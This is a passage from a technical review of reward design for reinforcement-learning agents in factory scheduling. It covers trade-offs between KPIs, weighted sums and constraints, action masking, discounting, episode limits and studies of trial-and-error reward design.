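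In scenario 2, the best rule was first in, first out, which moves the order that has been in the system longest. Its alpha was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for nearest job first and 0.47 for the same agent design trained in that scenario. The agent's clearest advantage is therefore that one reward and one set of inputs worked well in both scenarios, while an engineer would have had to switch rules.

Alpha also contains a judgement about what matters. In its usual form, it comes from the equation

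$$\text{flow factor}=1+\alpha\,\frac{u}{1-u},$$

where the flow factor is an order's total time in the system divided by its processing time. Alpha therefore measures how long orders wait compared with what the utilisation would lead one to expect. For two systems with equal waits, the busier one has the lower alpha. It ranks the agent with 82.0% utilisation and a waiting time of 88.1 above the one with 77.1% and 69.4. A factory that has promised its customers short delivery times might well prefer the second.

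These two agents are also the only evidence of a real conflict between utilisation and waiting time in scenario 1. Kuhnle and colleagues report results for 36 agents and four rules, and each of the others has both lower utilisation and a longer waiting time than at least one of these two. The agent with the higher utilisation leads the other by 4.9 percentage points, but its waiting time is 18.7 units longer. The gap may change if the experiment is repeated, because picking the best of 40 noisy results favours lucky ones. Rinciog and Meyer include ways to avoid such cherry-picking in their proposed standards for scheduling research.

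### Throughput and tardiness in larger chip factories

In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) tested rewards built from throughput and tardiness in three simulated factories. MiniFab has five machines and three products. The other two each have more than 1,000 machines; one is the public model SMT2020, and the other uses data from a real factory.

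Before training any agents, they compared five dispatching rules on the two public models. In the table, the highest value in each column is scaled to 100. The critical-ratio rule compares the time left until a job is due with the time it still needs. In SMT2020, the rules only break ties that remain after accounting for urgent jobs and machine set-ups.

| Rule | MiniFab wafers | MiniFab tardiness | SMT2020 wafers | SMT2020 tardiness |
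|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Critical ratio | 99.5 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 2.4 |
| Shortest remaining processing time | 100.0 | 61.5 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| Shortest processing time | 98.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 100.0 |
| Earliest due date | 99.2 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 25.3 |

In MiniFab, throughput and tardiness rank the five rules identically. But throughput varies by only about 2%, while tardiness varies by almost 40%, which makes throughput a weak signal for an agent that should deliver on time. In SMT2020, the rankings differ only at the top, where first in, first out finishes slightly more wafers but critical ratio has less tardiness. Choosing the rule with the highest throughput would therefore mean a third more tardiness than critical ratio, even though throughput looks like an excellent proxy for tardiness across all five rules.

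Stöckermann and colleagues then trained PPO agents to dispatch at the lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. They compared four rewards, each recalculated hourly over the previous 24 hours. Let $T$ be the number of wafers finished in that time and $W$ the number still in the factory. $D_{out}$ is the tardiness of the finished wafers and $D_{in}$ that of the unfinished ones, measured against a due date for each step.

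| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| A | $T$ |
| B | $D_{in}$ |
| C | $\dfrac{T\,(W+T)}{T D_{out}+W D_{in}}$ |
| D | $\dfrac{T}{(T D_{out}+W D_{in})(W+T)}$ |

The published formula for reward B has no minus sign, so it would reward the agent for lateness. The program presumably used it as a penalty.

C and D look alike but lead to different priorities. If $D_{out}$ and $D_{in}$ are averages per wafer, as the weighting suggests, C is throughput divided by the average tardiness of all wafers. D is C divided by $(W+T)^2$, so it also strongly penalises work in progress. If a factory halved $W+T$ without changing throughput or average tardiness, C would stay the same and D would become four times as large. D rises with throughput only while $T$ is smaller than $W$, which by Little's law means an average flow time of more than a day. Flow times that long are normal for a chip factory.

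Stöckermann and colleagues chose D because it worked best in MiniFab, but they show the comparison only as training curves. They also tried calculating the rewards from the last hour alone, which made training much less stable, especially for the combined rewards, because these become extremely large when tardiness is close to zero for an hour. The agent learned faster with reward B this way, they think because the tardiness of all unfinished wafers changes more smoothly than figures based on the few just finished.

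Even with reward D, PPO achieved significant improvements only in MiniFab, where orders take a few days. In the larger factories, orders take many weeks, and the effect of one decision is hard to find among thousands of others. An evolution strategy did better. It tries many slightly different neural networks, runs each through several simulated weeks, and keeps the changes that gave the best overall KPIs. On the model of the real factory, it reduced tardiness by up to 4% and raised throughput by up to 1%, compared with dispatching rules that experts had tuned.

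Better policies therefore existed, but PPO did not find them. The evolution strategy improved both throughput and tardiness, so a conflict between the two can't explain PPO's failure. However, the evolution strategy also used a different objective, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. For the public models, the objective was to minimise the tardiness of finished wafers, multiplied by at least ten if throughput or the tardiness of unfinished wafers became worse than under the existing rules. This objective did not work well for the real factory, where even maintaining throughput was difficult, so Stöckermann and colleagues instead used total tardiness multiplied by the inverse square of throughput. Under that objective, the agent can give up 1% of throughput for a reduction of about 2% in tardiness. The improvement also varied when they tested the trained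 agent on other mixes of products, and each KPI was slightly worse than under the existing rules in at least one test.

### Five rewards for a gantry

Some factories use a gantry, a robot that moves along an overhead rail, to load and unload machines. A machine may have to wait for the gantry even when it has work to do. In *Simulation study on reward function of reinforcement learning in gantry work cell scheduling* (2019), Ou and colleagues compared five rewards for such a work cell, aiming to produce as many parts as possible.

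Coberger (2023), in *Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning based Gantry Robot Scheduling*, describes five reward functions. Three penalised waiting, one at the last machine, one at the machine that loses the most time to breakdowns, and one at all machines together. A fourth penalised lost production, calculated as the time the slowest machine stood still divided by the time it needs per part. The fifth added the production expected to be lost to a future breakdown, given the current state of the line.

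The fifth reward gave the highest output, and the fourth was only slightly behind. Training with rewards that penalised waiting at the last machine or at all machines gave about the same output as a fixed rule that serves machines in the order of their requests. According to the study's abstract, only the reward that reflected a better understanding of the system outperformed the others.

Waiting does not always reduce output. *Adaptive Mobile Robot Scheduling in Multiproduct Flexible Manufacturing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Waseem and Chang, 2023) explains this with an "opportunity window", the longest time a machine can stop without any permanent loss of production. Suppose the slowest machine needs 2 minutes per part and has 10 parts waiting in front of it. If an earlier machine stops for 15 minutes, the slowest machine has enough parts to keep working, and the line loses no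 output. If the earlier machine stops for 30 minutes, the slowest machine runs out of parts after 20 minutes and is idle for 10, so the line loses 5 parts. A reward based on total waiting would penalise the harmless stop half as much as the one that lost 5 parts.

Only one KPI mattered in the gantry cell, so a conflict between KPIs can't explain the weaker results. Total waiting time was a poor proxy for output.

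Lost production can be a poor proxy when the line makes several products. Waseem and Chang trained a mobile robot to supply such a line, once with a penalty for lost production alone and once with a second penalty for making too few or too many of each product. In a line with five machines and three products, only the policy trained with both penalties met the weekly demand. The other policy kept the slowest shared machine running regardless of which products customers had ordered. The estimated weekly profit was about $241 with both penalties, $219 with the lost-production penalty alone, and $146 when requests were served in order.

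### Finding out what went wrong

In *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Order Dispatching*, Kuhnle, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) warn that a high and stable reward during training does not guarantee good control, and recommend checking the KPIs and the agent's behaviour as well. They also recommend leaving out of the reward any part of a KPI that the agent can't influence. Flow time, for example, includes processing time, which a dispatcher usually can't change, so their reward uses only waiting time.

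When an agent does poorly on the KPI, either the training failed or the reward is a poor proxy for the KPI. A designer can tell which by using the same reward to score a policy that does better on the KPI, such as a simple rule or an agent trained with a different reward. A higher score than the original agent's suggests that the training failed, while a lower score suggests that the reward is a poor proxy. Kuhnle and colleagues could have checked their waiting-time reward by using it to score the agent they trained on utilisation, but they don't report such a test.

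If nobody can find a policy that improves one KPI without making another worse, the conflict is probably real. More training or a more accurate formula won't remove it, and the factory's managers have to decide how much of one KPI to give up for the other.

If training has failed, the objective may be fine and the agent may only need earlier feedback. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024), an agent decides which of eight products to make next, mainly to avoid idle time. Penalising idle time itself would have given the agent no feedback until a buffer ran empty, so the designers set the penalty to the next 24 hours' demand for a product divided by how long its buffer would last. With the same demand, a buffer that will last one hour incurs ten times the penalty of one that will last ten, although neither has caused idle time yet. This worked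 much better in training. It also replaced the objective with a proxy, so the designers would still need to check that the agent isn't building up more stock than it takes to prevent idle time.

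## Weights, penalties, discounting and episode ends as parts of the objective

Most published rewards set the trade-off between KPIs with a weight in a configuration file, next to the learning rate. The same file usually holds the penalty for a forbidden action, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. Designers often adjust these parts of the objective until training goes well, but each of them can change which policy is best.

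### A weight is an exchange rate

A weighted sum multiplies each term of the reward by a weight and adds the results. In the three-job example from the first section, suppose the agent loses 1 point for every hour of total flow time and $w$ points for every hour of tardiness. It then loses $20+6w$ points for the order A-B-C, $22+2w$ for A-C-B, and 26 for C-A-B. A-B-C is best when $w$ is below 0.5, A-C-B when it is between 0.5 and 2, and C-A-B when it is above 2. Compared with C-A-B, A-C-B saves four hours of flow time but makes C two hours late, which is worthwhile under this reward only if $w$ is below 2.

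Changing a term's units changes how much it counts relative to the other terms. If a programmer sets $w=0.1$ and later records tardiness in minutes instead of hours, the penalty for an hour's tardiness rises from 0.1 to 6 points, and the best order changes from A-B-C to C-A-B. Standardising a term has a similar effect, because dividing it by its standard deviation $\sigma$ changes its effective weight from $w$ to $w/\sigma$.

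In *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026) combine five reward terms with different units. Their agent chooses the next lot of wafers for every machine in a chip factory simulated from real industrial data. Three terms penalise the chosen lot's processing time, the machine's idle time before the lot starts, and any violation of the time limits that prevent corrosion. The other two reward increases in wafer moves and in average utilisation, both measured over a recent window. The researchers ran a random policy for 90 shifts, calculated each term's mean and standard deviation, and used these fixed values to standardise the terms throughout training.

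Scaling the terms by fixed figures keeps the trade-off between them from drifting as the agent improves, but the trade-off still depends on how a random dispatcher behaves. If idle time had a standard deviation of 20 minutes under the random policy and processing time one of 60, equal weights would unintentionally penalize a minute of idleness as much as three minutes of processing.

Yeganeh and colleagues also changed the weights between training phases. The agent received only the three terms for single decisions while it learned from recorded data, then only the two system-wide terms while it learned in the simulator. In a separate test with PPO agents trained from scratch in the simulator, throughput was 15.9% above first-in-first-out with the system-wide terms alone and 14.0% above it with all five. Both figures are uncertain by about 4 percentage points, so the difference may be due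 to chance. The shortest-processing-time rule gained 13.9% without any training, and the penalty on processing time may have pulled the agent towards that rule.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained an agent at Amazon to regulate the machines that label packages. Running the machines too fast jams the conveyors downstream, while running them too slowly makes packed boxes pile up upstream. Downstream congestion was already a percentage, but the backlog was a number of packages, so they converted the backlog into the share of recently packed boxes that still had no label. They then combined the two percentages using weights that add up to 1.

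With an upstream weight of 0.3, one percentage point of congestion counts as much as 2.3 points of backlog. Converting the backlog to a percentage also makes the penalty for a waiting package depend on how busy the warehouse is. One unlabelled package is 0.1% of the total when workers have recently packed 1,000 boxes, but only 0.01% when they have packed 10,000. A longer queue may well be acceptable in a busy warehouse, but here that preference is a side effect of putting two numbers on the same scale.

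Li and colleagues write that the weights "can be treated as hyper-parameters and tuned during model training". With an upstream weight of 0.1 or 0.3, the policies improved steadily with more training data, while weights of 0.5 or more gave less stable results. The researchers also favor the lower weights because downstream jams affect more of the warehouse. Only this second reason helps decide what the warehouse's priorities should be. If managers cared most about the backlog, unstable training would be a reason to look for a better algorithm rather than to lower the weight. All of these results are estimates from historical logs, since the agent never controlled the live warehouse.

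### When other agents' jobs have a weight of zero

Leaving something out of a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Pol, Baer and colleagues (2021), in *Global Reward Design for Cooperative Agents to Achieve Flexible Production Control*, studied this with three agents, each steering one product around a conveyor with six machines. Under the local reward, an agent gains 2 points for each of its four operations and loses 0.1 for every unit of time. Before discounting, the total is 8 minus a tenth of the product's own completion time, so an agent loses no reward for delaying another product.

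They compared the local reward with two rewards that depend on the makespan of all three products. In one, the agents trained on the local reward for half the time and then continued with their positive rewards multiplied by a global factor. The factor was 0.8 for a poor makespan and rose to about 3 for an excellent one. Over ten test scenarios, the average makespan was about 10% shorter than with the local reward and the same amount of training. It was shorter in six scenarios and slightly longer in three. The other design gave a single reward at the end, 8 minus a tenth of the makespan, and did about as well with much less engineering.

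Pol and colleagues designed a scenario to require cooperation, and one agent learned to take slower machines so that another could finish almost 15 time units earlier. Simulated annealing, a general search method, found schedules that were 6% shorter on average, but took about 15 minutes to find each one.

The local reward has another problem besides selfishness. The three local rewards add up to 24 minus a tenth of the total flow time, so even agents that cooperated perfectly to maximise the sum would minimise total flow time rather than makespan.

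### A compromise that no weights will select

Some compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose plan X scores 10 on one KPI and 0 on another, plan Y scores 0 and 10, and plan Z scores 4 on both. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, X totals $10w$, Y totals $10(1-w)$ and Z totals 4. Since $w$ or $1-w$ must be at least 0.5, X or Y always totals at least 5, which is more than Z.

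This is no loss if only the averages matter. A factory that alternated weekly between X and Y would average 5 on both KPIs, which is better than Z. More generally, as *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the achievable average returns form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums can therefore find every efficient trade-off if policies are allowed to choose at random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic.

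Now suppose a contract requires at least 4 on both KPIs every week. Alternating fails every single week, because one KPI is always at zero, while Z succeeds every week. Let $J$ be the pair of scores in a week and let $f(J)$ be 1 if both are at least 4 and 0 otherwise. For the alternating plan,

$$f(\mathbb{E}[J]) = f(5,5) = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(J)] = 0.$$

*gTLO* (2022) describes the left-hand quantity, which scores the average result, as the typical goal in this field. The contract depends on the right-hand quantity, which averages the weekly scores.

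*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods on a standard test problem with compromises like Z. Even with 11 weight settings, the weighted sum missed some of these compromises. Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores a plan by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, did better but also missed some. If the ideal is 10 on both KPIs and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 for X and Y but 6 for Z, so the rule selects Z.

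Nonlinear scores make learning harder. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that ordinary methods rely on rewards adding up from step to step, which they don't do under a nonlinear score. The best decision on Friday then depends on what the factory has already achieved that week, so the agent's state has to include that progress.

### Stating a limit instead of a price

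The contract's requirement is easier to write as a constraint, maximising one KPI provided that the other is at least 4 every week. This selects Z directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements because a fixed penalty may be unable to reproduce them.

Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for angles between 0° and 90°, provided that $\sin x$ stays below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the minimum is at 30°. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$, and no value of $c$ gives 30°. When $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit. When $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0°, where $\sin x$ is far below the limit but $\cos x$ has its worst possible value.

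Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be expensive to find. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, a neural network could use at most half of its parameters, and it took seven full training runs to find a penalty that achieved this. They suggest adjusting the penalty during training instead. If $g$ is the average tardiness and the limit is 2 hours, the penalty per hour $\lambda$ changes by

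$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(g-2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty rises while tardiness is above 2 hours and falls while it is below. Managers can check whether the factory meets a limit of 2 hours, and they will notice if somebody raises it to 3. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as surely, but can look like routine tuning.

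They don't recommend constraints for ordinary preferences, where a weighted sum may be more suitable. A limit on the *average* of each KPI would still allow the factory to alternate between X and Y, so the limit in the contract has to apply to each week separately.

### Charging for a forbidden action or removing it

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Production Scheduling in Computer Server Industry* (Radman, Aqlan and colleagues, 2024), an agent assigns servers to 56 test cells. A cell with the wrong voltage or cooling can permanently damage a server. The agent gained 100 points each for matching voltage and cooling, and lost 100 for each mismatch. With this reward alone, it matched every server correctly but used only nine cells, and average utilisation was 12.1%.

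Radman and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for every hour a server waits. Penalties of 1, 5 and 10 points per hour raised utilisation to 39.2%, 42.5% and 41.1%. A simple rule that picks the compatible cell available soonest reached 42.4%. With the penalty of 10, the agent still made some mismatches after 2,000 training episodes.

They suggest that it may have needed more training, but the reward also allows mismatches. Getting one requirement wrong instead of right lowers the reward by 200 points, as much as 20 hours of waiting at 10 points per hour. An average test takes 30 hours, so sending a server to an incompatible cell can earn more than making it wait for one other server to finish. If the waiting penalty were 5 points per hour, a mismatch would have to save more than 40 hours to earn more.

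Masking, which they recommend as a remedy, removes the forbidden actions from the agent's choices. A policy network usually gives each action a score $z_i$ and chooses it with probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

To mask a forbidden action, the program replaces its score with a very large negative number, so its probability becomes zero. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models playing chess, formally connects masking to penalties. A finite penalty discourages forbidden actions, and as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy becomes the same as with a mask.

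Masking invalid actions and penalizing them can have very different effects during training. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that received penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. A drawback of masking is that the agent learns nothing about the actions it can't take. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* shows that the update doesn't change a masked action's score, but makes a permitted action less likely if it turns out badly.

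In experiments by Pol and colleagues, agents that received a single reward at the end of each episode hardly learned unless a mask blocked invalid moves, because they seldom completed an episode without making an invalid move. When agents received rewards at every step, the mask made the results clearly worse. Pol and colleagues concluded that the immediate penalty for an invalid move had helped the agents learn.

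An action mask can also encode preferences. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses one mask to exclude impossible moves, such as storing an item in a full lane, and others to force moves that are provably optimal whenever they are available. Neither kind rules out the best policy, but a mask based on a foreman's habits might, and the agent then couldn't learn that policy under any reward.

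### When a large penalty makes inaction best

Masks work only when the program can determine in advance that an action is forbidden. Suppose that starting a lot earns 10 points, but there is a 2% probability that the next machine breaks down and the lot corrodes while it waits. If the penalty for corrosion is $P$ points, starting is worth $10-0.02P$ on average and doing nothing is worth 0. Once $P$ exceeds 500, the best policy is never to start a lot. A designer who sets the penalty to 1,000 to show that corrosion is unacceptable therefore makes stopping production the best policy. Masking the start would also stop production. If the actual loss from a ruined lot is equivalent to 200 points, the penalty should be 200, which makes starting worth 6 points on average.

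Pol and colleagues saw a similar result when they first let their global factor fall to almost zero for long schedules. The reward for entering the right machine was then also almost zero, while the penalty was still 0.8 for entering a wrong one and only 0.1 for each step on the conveyor. In some tests, the agents circled on the conveyor without entering a machine. Keeping the factor at 0.8 or above solved the problem.

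### Discounting and the sums it breaks

The discount factor also determines which delays are worth avoiding. Kuhnle and colleagues used $\gamma=0.9$ per decision in their simulated work centre, so a result 10 decisions away counts for 35% of its value, and one 50 decisions away for 0.5%. They also tried a single reward after every 100 valid moves, which was worth about 0.003% of its nominal value at the start of the episode. Those agents chose only invalid moves for over a million steps. The long wait for a reward may have been enough to cause this, but the heavy discounting also gave them almost no incentive to reach it.

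Discounting also breaks the step-by-step rewards that otherwise add up to a KPI. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every hour that a job is late, with $\gamma=0.9$ per hour. A two-hour delay that starts now costs $1+0.9=1.9$. A ten-hour delay that starts in 20 hours costs only

$$0.9^{20}\times\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{1-0.9}\approx 0.79,$$

so the agent prefers the delay that is five times as long.

The same can happen with makespan. In the earlier example with jobs P and Q, rewarding the change in partial makespan gives undiscounted totals of −12 for the 12-hour schedule and −13 for the 13-hour one. With $\gamma=0.8$ per decision, the totals become −8.23 and −7.92, so the longer schedule scores higher because its largest penalty comes last. The ranking reverses once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.87, in a problem with only four decisions. A single final reward of minus the makespan avoids this problem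 in a standard job shop, because every schedule takes the same number of decisions and discounting shrinks all the final rewards by the same factor.

### Discounting per decision or per hour

Most programs discount once per decision, however long the decision takes to carry out. Suppose a transporter can complete an order with two long trips that take an hour in total, or with five short ones that take 25 minutes. The last trip earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9 per decision, this reward is worth 9.0 after two trips and 6.6 after five, so the slower plan has the higher value. With a factor of 0.9 per hour, the reward is still worth 9.0 after the two long trips but 9.6 after the five short ones, which makes the faster plan better. To discount by time, the program multiplies each reward by $\gamma^{t}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per hour and $t$ is the number of hours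 since the start.

Discounting per decision also makes the agent most short-sighted when the shop is busiest. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward loses half its value after about 6.6 decisions. That is 66 minutes if the agent decides every ten minutes, but less than seven if it decides every minute.

The warehouse agent of Li and colleagues avoids this because it makes a decision every 15 minutes. They recommend choosing the discount factor based on how long an action affects the system. With $\gamma=0.6$, about 87% of the total weight falls within the first hour. Congestion two hours ahead gets less than 2% of its full weight, which is reasonable only if the current settings have little effect by then. In their tests, discount factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar estimated results.

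A factory that runs continuously could do without discounting and maximise the average reward per step. Yeganeh and colleagues call this arguably more natural for a chip factory, but they use $\gamma=0.99$ to stay compatible with standard algorithms. (Values very close to 1 can make learning unstable, because the estimates then depend on increasingly distant results.)

Switching to average reward would also require a different reward. Their system-wide terms pay for *changes* in throughput and utilisation. Let $x_k$ be the level of one of these measures after $k$ periods. Without discounting, the changes add up to the final level minus the initial one, so their long-run average is zero for any policy, good or bad. With discounting, the total is

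$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k(x_{k+1}-x_k) = -x_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k x_{k+1},$$

which is higher for policies that keep the level high. In this case, then, discounting is what makes the reward favour high throughput at all. The identity describes an ordinary discounted return. Yeganeh and colleagues train on groups of overlapping events, so it may not describe exactly what their agents learned.

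### Episodes that end after 100 moves

A dispatching simulation has no natural end, so the designer has to choose when an episode ends. Kuhnle and colleagues normally ended an episode after 100 valid moves, but also tried ending it after 100 loading moves or 100 unloading moves. When only loading moves count, the agent can collect extra reward by unloading first, because unloading earns a reward without bringing the end closer. This should reduce inventory, while counting only unloading moves should increase it.

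The agent's inputs don't show how far the episode has progressed, so given what it can observe, any loading move has roughly a 1% chance of being the last. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted rewards after a move are worth about nine typical moves. If the program counts no reward after the episode ends, the rule therefore acts like a penalty on each loading move of about 9% of a typical move's reward.

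The table shows the measured results for the utilisation and waiting-time rewards. As before, the bottleneck is transport in scenario 1 and the machines in scenario 2. Each cell lists the results for episodes that end after 100 loading moves, after 100 valid moves and after 100 unloading moves, in that order.

| Reward and scenario | Inventory | Waiting time | Utilisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, scenario 1 | 11.7 / 12.9 / 13.2 | 90.0 / 96.3 / 95.3 | 80.0 / 79.5 / 81.4 |
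| Utilisation, scenario 2 | 22.6 / 23.1 / 24.0 | 119.7 / 120.3 / 123.4 | 86.6 / 87.1 / 87.0 |
| Waiting time, scenario 1 | 6.2 / 7.7 / 8.6 | 72.8 / 80.9 / 83.8 | 54.4 / 52.8 / 52.6 |
| Waiting time, scenario 2 | 18.9 / 19.4 / 20.0 | 107.2 / 106.3 / 106.7 | 77.5 / 77.6 / 78.2 |

Most of the shifts are small, but inventory follows the predicted order in all four rows. If every order were equally likely, this would happen by chance about once in 1,300 times. Waiting time and utilisation are less consistent.

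Kuhnle and colleagues also ended episodes after a fixed amount of simulated time and saw no apparent effect. With the waiting-time reward, however, utilisation rose from 52.8% to 57.4% in scenario 1 and from 77.6% to 79.4% in scenario 2. A time limit encourages quicker trips because they fit more rewarded moves into the episode, and the waiting-time reward otherwise does little to encourage them. With the utilisation reward, the time limit made almost no difference. Three runs per setting are too few to show whether the time limit caused the rise.

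If the episode limit exists only to make training convenient, the designer can remove its effect by having the program add the agent's estimate of discounted future rewards at the cut-off, instead of counting those rewards as zero. Loading and unloading moves then carry no extra penalty if the estimate is accurate.

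## How designers choose a reward function and check it

Most designers choose a reward's weights, penalties and other parts by trial and error. They write a formula, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the formula and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. That study and an earlier one on self-driving cars measured the problems this method can cause.

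### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is for the agent to be hungry on as few of them as possible. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, can't eat while thirsty, and becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

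They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the total time the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards. The table shows how similar some of the rankings were, where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
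|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C (a related algorithm) | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN (a neural form of Q-learning) | 107 | −0.04 |

A reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

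The ranking covers all of training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. The final policies may have differed less than these correlations suggest. Still, a factory that changes its discount factor or replaces its algorithm can't assume that a tuned reward will keep working. A comparison of two algorithms is also unfair if the designer tuned the reward on only one of them.

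### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward for the goal itself, 1 for every step without hunger, but 97% of the experts shaped the reward.

In 53% of cases, the expert's final reward did not encode the task. For at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward performed differently from the best policy for the goal. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners, so a designer who tested only neighbouring corners would have missed many of the faults.

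The main cause was that most experts rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These look reasonable as ratings, but an agent can collect 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water and drinking.

By a rough calculation, the best policy under this reward is never to eat if the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that goes to eat earns 0.3 a step on the way there, 1 a step for about ten steps of eating until it gets thirsty, and −1 a step on the way back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way out. Staying at the water earns 0.3 a step, or 0.17 if the agent is thirsty one step in ten. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

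Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts who could be assessed had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tried and dropped another reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger under DDQN in favor of one that produced about 1,000. The criterion is loose, since a factory that uses one algorithm doesn't need a reward that works with the other two. The invalid rewards are more worrying, because a better algorithm would only maximize them more effectively.

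One recommended approach is to write two reward functions. The first defines the problem and stays fixed, and the designer judges every agent by it. The second is meant to help the agent learn, and the designer may tune it like any other training setting.

### Published rewards that prefer a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* had already found similar faults in published reward functions. It reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, 13 of which used reward shaping, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. It examined eight of these 13 in detail, and none separated the shaping from the actual goal. Eight research groups described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

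*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight checks, some of which need no training. One check compares two drives that everybody would rank the same way. The car crashes halfway to its destination in one and stays parked in the other. Nine of the published rewards were described in enough detail for this comparison, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

Another check calculates how much risk a reward accepts. Let $G$ be the return of a drive and $p$ the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

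$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Under the reward, a car should drive if its probability of arriving safely is above $p$. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scores better than not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the review's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US. Only one of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

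The same calculation works for a factory. In the last section's example, the agent earned 10 points for starting a lot of wafers and lost 200 for ruining it. Under that reward, starting is better than waiting whenever the risk of ruin is below 5%. A planner who would refuse any risk above 1% is treating a ruined lot as a loss of 1,000 points, so either the penalty may be too small or the planner may be too cautious.

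A realistic penalty can lead a half-trained agent to do nothing. The review's remedy is to start with a smaller penalty, explicitly as a training aid, and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

### Placing machines on a shop floor with 117 rewards

Farwick and Schwede (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Production Planning and Control*, reviewed 20 studies of agents that release orders or schedule jobs in manufacturing, and found "a lack of theoretical guidance, particularly in reward design". They describe two cases where frequent rewards had unwanted effects. In one, the agents always favoured one of two product types because it brought rewards more often. In the other, an agent increased throughput by finishing as many early jobs as it could, but left a few later orders extremely overdue.

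In *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for a reward function more systematic. They collected eight reward design decisions from the literature, with 21 options in total.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| KPI | Of an order, of a machine, of the whole system, or combined |
| Timing | After each action, only after several actions or at the end, or both |
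| Form | Continuous or in categories |
| Curve | Polynomial or exponential |
| Range | Positive, negative or both |
| Normalisation | Yes or no |
| Illegal actions | Penalise them, restrict the available actions, or mask them |
| Missed targets | Penalise them or not |

These options can be combined in 1,728 ways, not counting the choice of numerical values. Wegmann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with one reward, changing one decision at a time, and building on whatever works best.

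Wegmann and colleagues tried this on data from a maker of special machinery. Before delivery, each machine needs space on the shop floor for installation and testing. The floor has 24 fields, and each order takes up one, two or four of them. The agent, trained with PPO, decides where each order goes and when work on it starts. The company wants to start work soon after a machine arrives and to deliver on time. Each training episode used 30 orders from a database of 10,971. To test a reward, the researchers had the trained agent plan five benchmark sets of 30 orders, ten times each.

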